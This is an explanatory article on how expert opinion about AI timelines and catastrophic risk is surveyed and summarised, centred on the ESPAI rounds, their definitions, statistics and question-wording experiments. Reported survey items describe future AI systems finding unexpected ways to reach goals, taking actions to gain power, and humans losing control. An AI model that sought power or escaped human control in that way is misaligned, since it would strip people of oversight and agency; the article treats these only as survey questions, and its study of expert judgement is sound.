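# Expert opinion on AI progress and risk: how it is sampled, summarised and reported

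## What expert opinion on AI is and how it is measured

Expert opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) is what researchers, forecasters, company staff and other specialists believe about when AI will match human abilities and how much harm it may do. Research groups gather these beliefs through surveys, forecasting panels, interviews and structured rounds of rating, and some experts volunteer theirs in open letters or to journalists. The results reach the public as dates or percentages, such as an even chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047, or a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) as the longest-running study of its kind. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

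### Why people ask experts

An insurer who wants the chance that a driver will crash next year can count past crashes. Nobody can do the same for human extinction through AI, or for machines that take over all human work, because neither has ever happened. Historical analogies are of limited value for the same reason, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out. (Their review, for the research organisation RAND, is itself mostly the work of language models, which drafted the text under the researchers' direction.)

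Forecasts of AI progress must rely on indirect methods, such as extrapolating trends in computing power, comparing AI with earlier technologies, building economic models, or asking people who know the subject. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) treat researchers' answers as one noisy source among several in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their paper on the 2023 ESPAI round. Researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, which helps them make educated guesses, but the paper notes that they are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

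There is some reason to doubt that expertise improves forecasts at all. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the first ESPAI round, cites a long-term study in which political experts predicted events less well than crude statistical extrapolation did. It counters that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been regular, and that an average of many forecasts usually beats a forecast picked at random. This argument is stronger for forecasts of dates than for forecasts of disasters, because experts can learn from decades of data on hardware prices but have no such data on extinction.

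Grace offers a different defence in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She argues that a government that speeds up or regulates a technology is already relying on a guess about its effects, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unacknowledged guess. She adds that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe, and that a survey can refute this even if all its forecasts are wrong. The second point doesn't depend on forecasting skill, because a survey is direct evidence of what researchers believe and only indirect evidence of what will happen.

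### Who counts as an expert

Most large surveys go to people who publish at machine-learning conferences. These researchers can judge what current methods do well, where they fail and how quickly their own subfield has moved. Their training prepares them much less well to judge how fast firms will adopt a tool or what governments will allow. Academics among them also tend to avoid speculation. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, traces this habit to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad name for having promised too much. The essay describes academics as still somewhat more cautious today, though the subject now requires less speculation because so many capabilities already exist.

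Staff at frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, see systems before release and know their employers' plans. They also have a financial interest in the technology, which may bias their forecasts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of scenarios in which AI speeds up its own development explosively. Twenty-five interviews are too few to estimate the size of that difference reliably, and they do not establish its cause, because company researchers' inside knowledge and their enthusiasm for the technology would both produce it.

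AI safety researchers study how advanced systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. They know the arguments and the recorded failures in more detail than most other AI researchers. But people who already think the danger is large are more likely to choose this work, so a high average risk estimate among them partly reflects who enters the field.

Economists and policy specialists know about adoption, labour markets and institutions, and often forecast a different event than computer scientists do. Sarma and colleagues observe that computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists forecast when it will change the economy. One expert may predict human-level AI by 2030 and another no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both may be right. American factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector.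 Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the delay for AI may not be as long.

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Most are generalists, practised in using probabilities and base rates but with no special knowledge of AI. Their answers can differ sharply from specialists' answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI might soon advance as far in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. It is unclear which group to trust more on such a question, because a good record on events a few months away does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented ones.

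The groups overlap. A safety researcher at a frontier company who publishes at a major conference belongs to three of them.

### What the forecasts are about

Much apparent disagreement about dates comes from experts forecasting different events. In the ESPAI surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In 2023, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. "Every task" is a demanding standard because it includes wiring a new house as well as proving a theorem.

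The term HLMI is older than this definition. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts about HLMI in 2012 and 2013 and defined it less strictly, as a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Someone could therefore expect HLMI in 2035 under their definition and in 2060 under ESPAI's without contradiction. The two definitions are easy to confuse, and Sarma and colleagues attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to an ESPAI result.

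Full automation of labor (FAOL), also from the ESPAI surveys, is the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition, too, is about feasibility, although some later accounts describe it as requiring deployment. Respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI, even though a job consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job.

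Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the loosest of these terms. It broadly means AI at or above human level across a wide range of intellectual work, but definitions vary. OpenAI's charter specifies most economically valuable work. Other definitions require the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, or the ability to pursue complex goals without human direction. The news site Cybernews, which polled 103 researchers in October 2026, asked about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the poll, reports that 22.3% of them answered that AGI already exists. A system can meet the Cybernews definition and still be unable to wire a house, so that answer does not conflict with an HLMI date in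 the 2040s.

### Four things called "sentiment"

News reports often speak of expert "sentiment", or call researchers optimistic or alarmed. These terms can refer to a forecast of a date, a probability of harm, a level of worry or a preference about policy. Grace and colleagues asked about all four separately in one survey. They asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, and how probable respondents thought it was that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They also asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, from deepfakes to economic inequality, and what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most hopeful for humanity.

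Suppose a researcher named Mara answers these questions. She gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and extinction or disempowerment a 2% chance. She thinks AI-made disinformation deserves "extreme" concern. She ticks "somewhat faster" for the pace of progress.

A reporter who saw only Mara's date could say she expects upheaval within a decade. On its own, her 2% would make her look calm, her view of disinformation would make her look alarmed, and her last answer would make her look like an opponent of a slowdown. But her answers are consistent. She worries about disinformation because she thinks it is likely and damaging, even if it doesn't lead to extinction. She wants faster progress because she expects medical benefits and doubts that delay would lower the 2%. If she came to believe that delay would lower it, or gave more weight to a small chance of losing everything, she could switch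 to "much slower" without changing her date or her probability.

Actual survey answers diverge in the same way. Of the respondents in 2023 who thought good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The question about worry is also ambiguous, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. A respondent may call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both, and the data don't show which.

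### Samples and averages

The population of a survey is everyone whose views the organisers want to describe, such as all AI researchers in the world. The sampling frame is the list from which they choose whom to invite, such as everyone who published at last year's main conferences. An engineer who publishes nothing is in the population but not in the frame, so she can't be invited. Frontier AI companies now publish less at the conferences that supply the ESPAI list, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers therefore think the survey probably under-represents those companies' researchers.

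Some studies use a convenience sample, questioning whoever is easy to reach instead of sampling from a list. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares one such sample with ESPAI. Before an event at Harvard University, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%. The median AI researcher in ESPAI gave 5% on a very similar question in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to be typical of anyone else, but the paper also lists differences in wording, answer format and date that may have widened the gap. Describing a sample as "representative" gives little assurance that it is. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers with surveys of the public about AI and found that 14 claimed representative samples while using the term inconsistently.

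The response rate is the share of invited people who reply. If 1,000 researchers are invited and 200 reply, it is 20%. Nonresponse bias arises when the people who reply hold different views from those who do not. Suppose half of the 1,000 are worried about AI, and 30% of the worried reply but only 10% of the rest. The organisers then receive 150 worried answers and 50 others, and report that 75% of researchers are worried when only 50% are. Inviting ten times as many people would not reduce this error. If both halves replied at a rate of 5% instead, the response rate would be lower but the result would, on average, be right. Readers therefore cannot judge the bias from the response rate alone. They also need some evidence about the people who did not reply.

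The median and the mean can give very different summaries of the same survey answers. Suppose five researchers put the probability of catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%. The median, the middle answer when they are put in order, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 16%. If the most pessimistic researcher moved from 64% to 90%, the mean would rise to about 21% and the median would stay at 5%. The ESPAI answers show a similar gap. In 2023, the median on one extinction question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

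The 95th percentile is the value that 95% of answers do not exceed. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the same ESPAI question ran from 0% to 70%, so the 5th percentile was 0% and the 95th was 70%.

That range measures disagreement between people, not how uncertain each person is. A researcher who gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100 is describing her own uncertainty, and a thousand colleagues could all give the same probabilities without disagreeing. Published aggregate forecasts combine many individual forecasts into a single curve, which mixes disagreement with individual uncertainty.

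### What "5%" means

A stated probability of extinction is a degree of belief, not a measured frequency or the share of researchers who expect extinction. A person who says 5% regards extinction as about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of twenty. If she is well calibrated, about one in twenty of the events to which she assigns 5% will happen. A median of 5% means that half of the respondents gave that figure or less and half gave that figure or more, so their answers may still differ widely.

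Some critics suspect that people unused to probabilities write 5% when they mean something far smaller. AI Impacts replies that a respondent who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1. This reasonably addresses the worry about rounding, but it doesn't show how firmly respondents believe the 5% figure, and changes in a question's wording can change such answers a lot.

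A percentage should also be reported with the event it refers to, the period it covers and any conditions attached. The ESPAI figure is for extinction or severe disempowerment. Some respondents estimated the chance within 100 years and others the chance at any time, and in a further question they had to assume that HLMI will exist. In late 2025 MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked 272 experts about catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A 10% chance of that is no more pessimistic than a 5% chance of extinction, because the event is much broader.

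### Kinds of study

The MIT project was a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing their peers' reasoning. A forecasting panel also surveys the same people repeatedly, but its questions usually have numerical answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces one such panel, LEAP, in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public every month. Open letters do not provide forecasts. People who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023 agreed that reducing the risk "should be a global priority", but did not give a date or a probability.

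Studies differ most in whether anyone can later check the answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* could compare a survey's forecasts with that year's results because the questions concerned measurable things such as benchmark scores. A forecast of a 5% chance of extinction can't be checked this way, because nobody would be alive to score it if extinction happened, and no single outcome can show that 5% was the right probability.

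| Kind of study | Who answers | How they come to take part | What they answer | Can events check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey | Authors at leading AI conferences | Organisers invite people from a list | Dates, probabilities, concern, preferred pace | Near-term milestones, yes; extinction risk, no |
| Forecasting panel | Specialists, superforecasters, sometimes the public | Organisers recruit them and return to them | Numerical forecasts | Often, once the date arrives |
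| Prediction platform or market | Anyone who registers | They volunteer | Dates or probabilities under written rules | Yes, if the rules are clear; the wait may be decades |
| Delphi study | Specialists from several fields | Organisers select or recruit them | Ratings of likelihood and severity, open to revision | Only for well-defined, dated events |
| Interview study | Usually a few dozen people | Organisers approach them | Open questions, with reasons | Seldom |
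| Open letter | Supporters of its text | They choose to sign | Agreement with a fixed statement | No |
| Personal probability | One prominent person | A journalist asks, or the person volunteers it | One number, often for a vague event | Seldom |
| Informal poll | Readers, event audiences, researchers within reach | Convenience | A few multiple-choice questions | Seldom |

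## Large surveys of published AI researchers

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a machine with the intelligence of an adult human. Few expected one within ten years, and many chose fifty years or more.

Surveys of this kind became common much later. Grace and colleagues list eight that other teams ran between 2009 and 2019. ESPAI is useful mainly because AI Impacts has repeated it. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in that round were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Changes in wording are therefore unlikely to explain differences between the rounds.

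### How a round works

The organisers choose whom to survey from published papers. For the first two rounds they used the previous year's papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 they added a third, ICLR, along with AAAI and IJCAI, which cover a wider range of AI topics, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). They individually email every author whose address they can find. They don't otherwise judge who counts as an expert, and they don't ask people to pass the survey on.

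AI Impacts deliberately keeps its survey invitation vague. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, because people who worry about AI might be more likely to open a survey about its dangers. To attract people with no strong feelings about the subject, AI Impacts also sends an announcement beforehand and many reminders afterwards, and pays respondents $50 for about 15 minutes of work.

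The full questionnaire is far too long to complete in a quarter of an hour, so the organisers randomly assign each respondent some of the questions. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the questions on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered those on full automation of labor (FAOL). Each respondent also considered four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Because the assignment is random, the people who answer a question should resemble the respondents as a whole, but each result is based on a smaller sample than the survey's total number of respondents.

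The 2023 survey had three versions of the extinction question, and each respondent was given one. Of the 2,778 respondents, 655 answered a version about extinction within 100 years, 1,321 answered one with no time limit, and 661 answered one about losing control of AI. Together they make up 95% of all respondents. The 655 figure has misled some readers, because on its own it can look as if three-quarters of respondents skipped the question. AI Impacts calculates that, on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

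For questions about dates, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them get fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and state how likely the milestone is by each. The other half get fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and state the year by which the milestone would be that likely. The organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50%, which need not be one that any respondent named. In 2016 the median answer for an even chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) was 100 years, or 2116, but the averaged curve reached 50% in 2136.

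### Dates in the four rounds

| Round | Field date | Venues | Invited | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Median for extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 5% (for an "extremely bad" outcome) |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | About 4,300 | 738 | 2060 (first reported as 2059) | 2164 | 5% |
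| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | The same six | 19,874 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The last column gives answers to the extinction question with no time limit, except in 2016, when the organisers asked only about "extremely bad" outcomes in general. In 2024 the organisers received 2,052 answers, and Portfolio explains that they dropped those from people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

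The HLMI date from the 2022 survey has been published as both 2059 and 2060. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), a preliminary report on the survey, gave 2059. Before publishing the 2023 results, Grace and her colleagues changed some of their code and cleaned the data more thoroughly, and got 2060 from the same answers. Both years are still cited, and Portfolio used 2059 in October 2026. The date therefore moved 12 or 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, depending on which 2022 figure is used.

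The same trend also looks different when measured in dates than in years remaining. The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but the number of years remaining fell from 45 to 37, mostly because six years had passed. By the end of 2024 it was 18. Of the 27-year fall since 2016, eight years are due to the passage of time and 19 to a revision of the forecast.

Most of that revision came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. A separate survey also suggests that little had changed before then. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports that AI and machine-learning researchers questioned in late 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Its definition was slightly looser, covering "every or almost every task" that humans can currently do. Researchers contacted for the first time gave answers similar to those in the 2016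 ESPAI.

The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds are an obvious explanation for the shift, though the survey can't isolate their effect. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the wider invitation list probably didn't cause the shift. They also tested the change among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and found p = .0001, meaning random variation alone would very rarely produce so large a difference.

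The forecasts for nearer events moved much less. The year by which HLMI had a 10% chance went from 2029 to 2027. For the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both rounds, the 50% year moved earlier by one year on average, though it moved later for 11 of them. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues traced back to 2016, researchers in the later rounds put 15 further away and only three closer. So researchers had not steadily come to expect everything sooner, even though their HLMI date moved much closer.

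The organisers also estimated the date indirectly, by asking respondents how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it and extending that rate into the future. Someone whose area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another 20. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave when asked directly about HLMI and far below the 93 years they gave for FAOL. The projection assumes a constant rate of progress, although 60% of respondents said that their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it.

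The forecast date for full automation of labour (FAOL) has moved less regularly than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023 and another 18 years earlier in 2024. The gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates was 69 years in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Differences in how the questions are asked may explain part of it. A writer can therefore cite either 2042 (HLMI) or 2098 (FAOL) from the 2024 round as the year when AI researchers expect machines to outdo people at everything.

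Both dates also come from answers that researchers gave in December 2024, although AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 round until September 2026. The 2042 figure therefore predates every AI system released in 2025 or 2026. Between two of the organisers' earlier rounds, the equivalent figure moved by more than a decade in fourteen months.

Respondents' beliefs about what would follow HLMI changed much less between surveys than their forecasts of when it would arrive. The organisers described an argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over nearly all research and development and so speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. In all three surveys, the median estimate of the chance of a dramatic acceleration in global technology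 was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty.

The averages also hide regional differences. In 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Grace and colleagues found that, in each of the first three rounds, people educated in Asia expected it significantly sooner than people educated in North America.

### What the extinction question covers

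The best-known number from ESPAI comes from a question about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". All three versions of the question contain this phrase. The general version includes no time limit or particular cause.

Two quite different outcomes count as a yes: human extinction, and a future in which people survive but have permanently lost power over what happens to them, perhaps because AI systems control the economy and the armed forces and nobody can regain control. The word "similarly" means the loss must be about as permanent and severe as extinction, so mass unemployment would not normally qualify, nor would a dictatorship that falls after thirty years. The question doesn't define disempowerment any further, so respondents have to decide for themselves what counts.

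AI Impacts chose the broad wording because it wanted to ask about any outcome that would effectively end humanity's prospects, not only literal extinction. As a result, nobody can work out the chance of literal extinction from the answers. If one researcher gives 9% to the death of everyone and 1% to permanent disempowerment, and another gives 1% and 9%, both enter 10%. The median could be 10% even if most respondents thought literal extinction very unlikely.

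Some respondents used the open-ended questions to mention risks other than extinction, and AI Impacts says that, in its experience, AI researchers commonly express more concern about other issues. It accepts that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, partly because the phrase may bring different causes to mind. For example, a reader may picture an engineered virus, while a respondent may have been thinking of humans gradually losing control over their institutions.

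All respondents also get a broader question, in which they assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median for the worst outcome was 5%, the same as on the general extinction question. Grace and colleagues take this to suggest that most people who gave probability to "extremely bad" outcomes meant extinction or disempowerment, not something milder. The means fit this reading less well, at 9% for the broad category and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. The broad category includes the narrower one, so it should get at least as much probability. Respondents may give less to the worst outcome because they have to divide 100% among five.

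The version about losing control raises a similar difficulty. It describes a narrower event than the general version because it specifies a cause, yet its median was 10% in both 2022 and 2023, against 5% for the general version. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, a difference of five percentage points between two such answers should not carry much weight.

### The risk answers in 2024

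For the general version of the question in 2024, Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across all three versions, the mean among the 1,489 respondents was 18.2%, with 51% giving at least a 10% chance and 26% giving at least a 25% chance. The Czech technology site SMARTmania similarly reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18% in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

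The median on the general version had been 5% in 2023, so it doubled in fourteen months. The doubling overstates the change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%, so the median will probably jump from 5% to 10% once more than half of them give 10% or more. In 2023 the share giving 10% or more was already between 41% and 51%, depending on the version, and a modest shift was enough to take it past half on the general version. The mean on that version rose by only about two percentage points, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

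Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the general extinction question hardly changed, although the 2022 figure rests on only 149 people. Over the same fourteen months, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, so researchers as a group apparently did not reason that AI arriving sooner must be more dangerous.

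In 2023 the organisers asked respondents how likely it was that some of the most advanced AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. More than 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% that they would often behave in ways that surprise people. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median below an even chance. Grace and colleagues point out that this trait is central to a well-known argument that AI could cause extinction, so its low rating may help explain why so many respondents expected surprising behaviour but gave single-digit probabilities of extinction.

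### Optimists who fear the worst

Dividing the respondents into optimists and pessimists hides how much their expectations overlap. In 2023, 68% were optimists, meaning they thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, while 59% of pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Across the whole sample, 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

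An optimist in this sense might give 30% to an extremely good future, 35% to a fairly good one, 20% to a neutral one, 9% to a fairly bad one and 6% to an extremely bad one. She thinks a good result is about four times as likely as a bad one, but she also sees a 6% chance of something like the end of humanity, a risk that would be intolerable in almost any other technology.

Grace and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that catastrophe is certain or implausible, which is a fair reading of the disagreement between respondents. The mixed answers of individual respondents need a little more caution, because some people shown five outcomes may give each a small probability simply because a zero seems overconfident. This matters more for the 64% figure, which counts any answer above zero, than for the 48% and 59% figures, which count only answers of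 5% or more.

### Pace, safety research and everyday harms

In 2024, 34% of respondents said a faster pace of AI progress would make them most hopeful, 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. In 2023 the figures were 38%, 27% and 35%. The combined share for a slower pace barely changed, but Portfolio notes that support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes one of the main objections to slowing down, that a careful company or country would fall behind a careless one. Someone could answer "much slower" and still oppose a pause by a single company, so the answers are weak evidence of support for any particular policy.

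Respondents agreed much more about research. In 2024, 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more or much more priority, compared with 70% in 2023. The organisers define this research as work that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than make them more capable. Their examples include making algorithms easier for humans to interpret, formal verification, policy research and work on long-term existential risks. A respondent who does not fear extinction but wants AI systems that doctors can check would therefore be among the 72%. In 2023, some respondents saw a definition that also mentioned bias in AI models, but this made no significant difference to the answers.

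The harms that worried the most researchers in 2024 were already familiar. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% were as concerned about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and rising inequality, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly set goals. Concern about false information and manipulation had been slightly more common in 2023, at 86% and 79%, even though the median for extinction was lower that year.

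The 2023 answers on badly set goals explain some of this ordering. The organisers summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A machine given a goal may sacrifice anything its instructions don't mention. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on at that time than other problems.

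In 2023, 55% of the 671 respondents who received the question said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due, to a large extent or almost entirely, to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues think this may reflect a belief that the general public misunderstands the field. A researcher can hold that belief and still, for different reasons, give human extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance.

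## Experiments on how question wording changes the answers

A researcher's stated forecast depends partly on how the survey asks for it. Organisers can measure this by writing two versions of a question, showing each respondent one at random, and comparing the answers.

To measure the effect of wording, researchers must assign the versions of a question to respondents at random. If one survey used one version in 2022 and another survey used a different version in 2023, the answers might differ because of the wording, because new AI systems had come out in between, or because different people replied. Random assignment within a single survey gives both groups about the same mix of optimists and pessimists, and everyone answers in the same few weeks. A difference between their answers that is too large to be chance must then come from the wording.

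Experiments on question wording can't show which version gets better answers. If two versions describe the same event, consistent respondents should give the same answers, so any gap is a framing effect. But a gap may be reasonable if one version describes a narrower event.

Some wording changes make almost no difference to the answers, such as the example about bias that the organisers added to the 2023 question on AI safety research. Respondents chose from five options, ranging from "much less" to "much more", so the wording probably affected their answers less than it would have if they had needed to enter a date or a percentage.

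### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

ESPAI has two versions of every question about dates, and each respondent gets the same version throughout. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), they work like this:

| Version | What the question gives | What the respondent supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | A small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%) | The number of years until HLMI is that likely to be feasible |
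| Fixed years | 10, 20 and 40 years from now | The probability that HLMI will be feasible by then |

For most other milestones, the last interval is 50 years. The organisers introduced the 40-year interval by mistake in an early round and kept it so the rounds would stay comparable.

Both versions ask for points on the same curve, which shows how likely HLMI is to have arrived by each future year. In their paper on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues call the two "logically equivalent" apart from the points they sample, but report that respondents did not treat them as equivalent on any of the prediction questions. The fixed-years version produced later dates in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2023, the averaged curve reached 50% after 17 years (2040) for the 875 people given fixed probabilities and after 34 years (2057) for the 837 given fixed years. The published date of 2047 comes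 from pooling the two groups.

This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. But the shift also appears when the wording stays the same, so the wording did not cause it. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, Grace and colleagues found that the typical 50% date moved about 12 years closer between the two rounds, plus or minus roughly five years. Comparing rounds is therefore safer than relying on any single date.

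The fixed-probabilities version also produced earlier dates in the 2016 and 2019 surveys. In 2016 it shortened individual forecasts by about 29%, after allowing for region, seniority, citations and gender, though this result was barely statistically significant. Baobao Zhang, Horowitz and their colleagues found a 57% reduction in their 2019 survey, which defined human-level machine intelligence differently, as machines that collectively outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. When they included both personal characteristics and features of the survey in one statistical model, the version of the question was the only significant predictor of a respondent's date. The 2016, 2019 and 2023 effect sizes are not strictly comparable, because the first two come from models of individual answers and the 2023 figures come from averaged curves.

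No ESPAI respondent answers both versions, so this example uses an invented one to show what the inconsistency would look like. Suppose Tomas gets the fixed-probabilities version on Monday. He gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 15 and 90% within 40. On Friday he gets the fixed-years version and gives HLMI a 15% chance within 10 years, 35% within 20 and 65% within 40.

Each set of answers is sensible on its own, but they can't both describe what Tomas believes. On Monday he gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 15 years, which implies at least a 50% chance within 20 years. On Friday he put the chance within 20 years at 35%. A straight line between his second and third answers on Friday reaches 50% at 30 years, twice as long as on Monday. The organisers would record a different forecast from him depending on which version the computer assigned him.

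Nobody has established why fixed years produce later dates, but the organisers' data-cleaning notes suggest one contributing cause. Some respondents seem to have thought the fixed-years question asked about each period separately. A person who means "20% in the first ten years, another 30% in the ten after that, and 50% later" may enter 20, 30 and 50. Those numbers are treated as running totals, so the recorded answer is an even chance after 40 years when the respondent meant 20. The organisers removed answers that added up to 100% only if the same person had also given impossible answers elsewhere, with probabilities that fell over time. Other such misreadings could remain in the data, though nobody knows how many.

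The fitted curves may also contribute. A respondent who gives HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years has not said when the chance will reach 50%, so the organisers use a formula to estimate that date. The formula assumes that the probability eventually reaches 100%, but as Horowitz and his co-authors point out, some respondents may think that HLMI will never arrive.

A larger sample would not remove the effect of wording. Averaging many forecasts works because those that are too early tend to offset those that are too late, but a wording that shifts most people's answers in the same direction also shifts the average. In 2016 Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which of the two wordings gives more accurate answers, so they averaged the results. This is a reasonable compromise, but the right answer need not lie between the two results.

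### All tasks and all jobs

The largest gap between two ESPAI dates comes from asking about jobs instead of tasks. The 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2023 (2116 against 2047) and 56 years later in 2024 (2098 against 2042). Respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

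The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is much narrower at low probabilities. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037.

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what accounts for it. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two definitions, read literally, give no reason to put FAOL decades later. If anything, the FAOL definition looks slightly easier to meet, because it requires only that people could build the machines.

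One explanation is that people do not think of a job as a collection of tasks. The word "task" suggests something short and well defined, such as translating a page. A respondent might imagine machines beating people at every such task while a head teacher still has to decide what matters and take responsibility when something goes wrong. Those are also tasks under the strict definition, but the respondent may not have counted them. To test this, organisers could ask the same people both questions in random order, then ask anyone who put FAOL later to name a job that machines could not do even if they could do every task. If most people revised one of their dates, they had probably overlooked the connection. If they named jobs and kept their dates, they were using the words differently.

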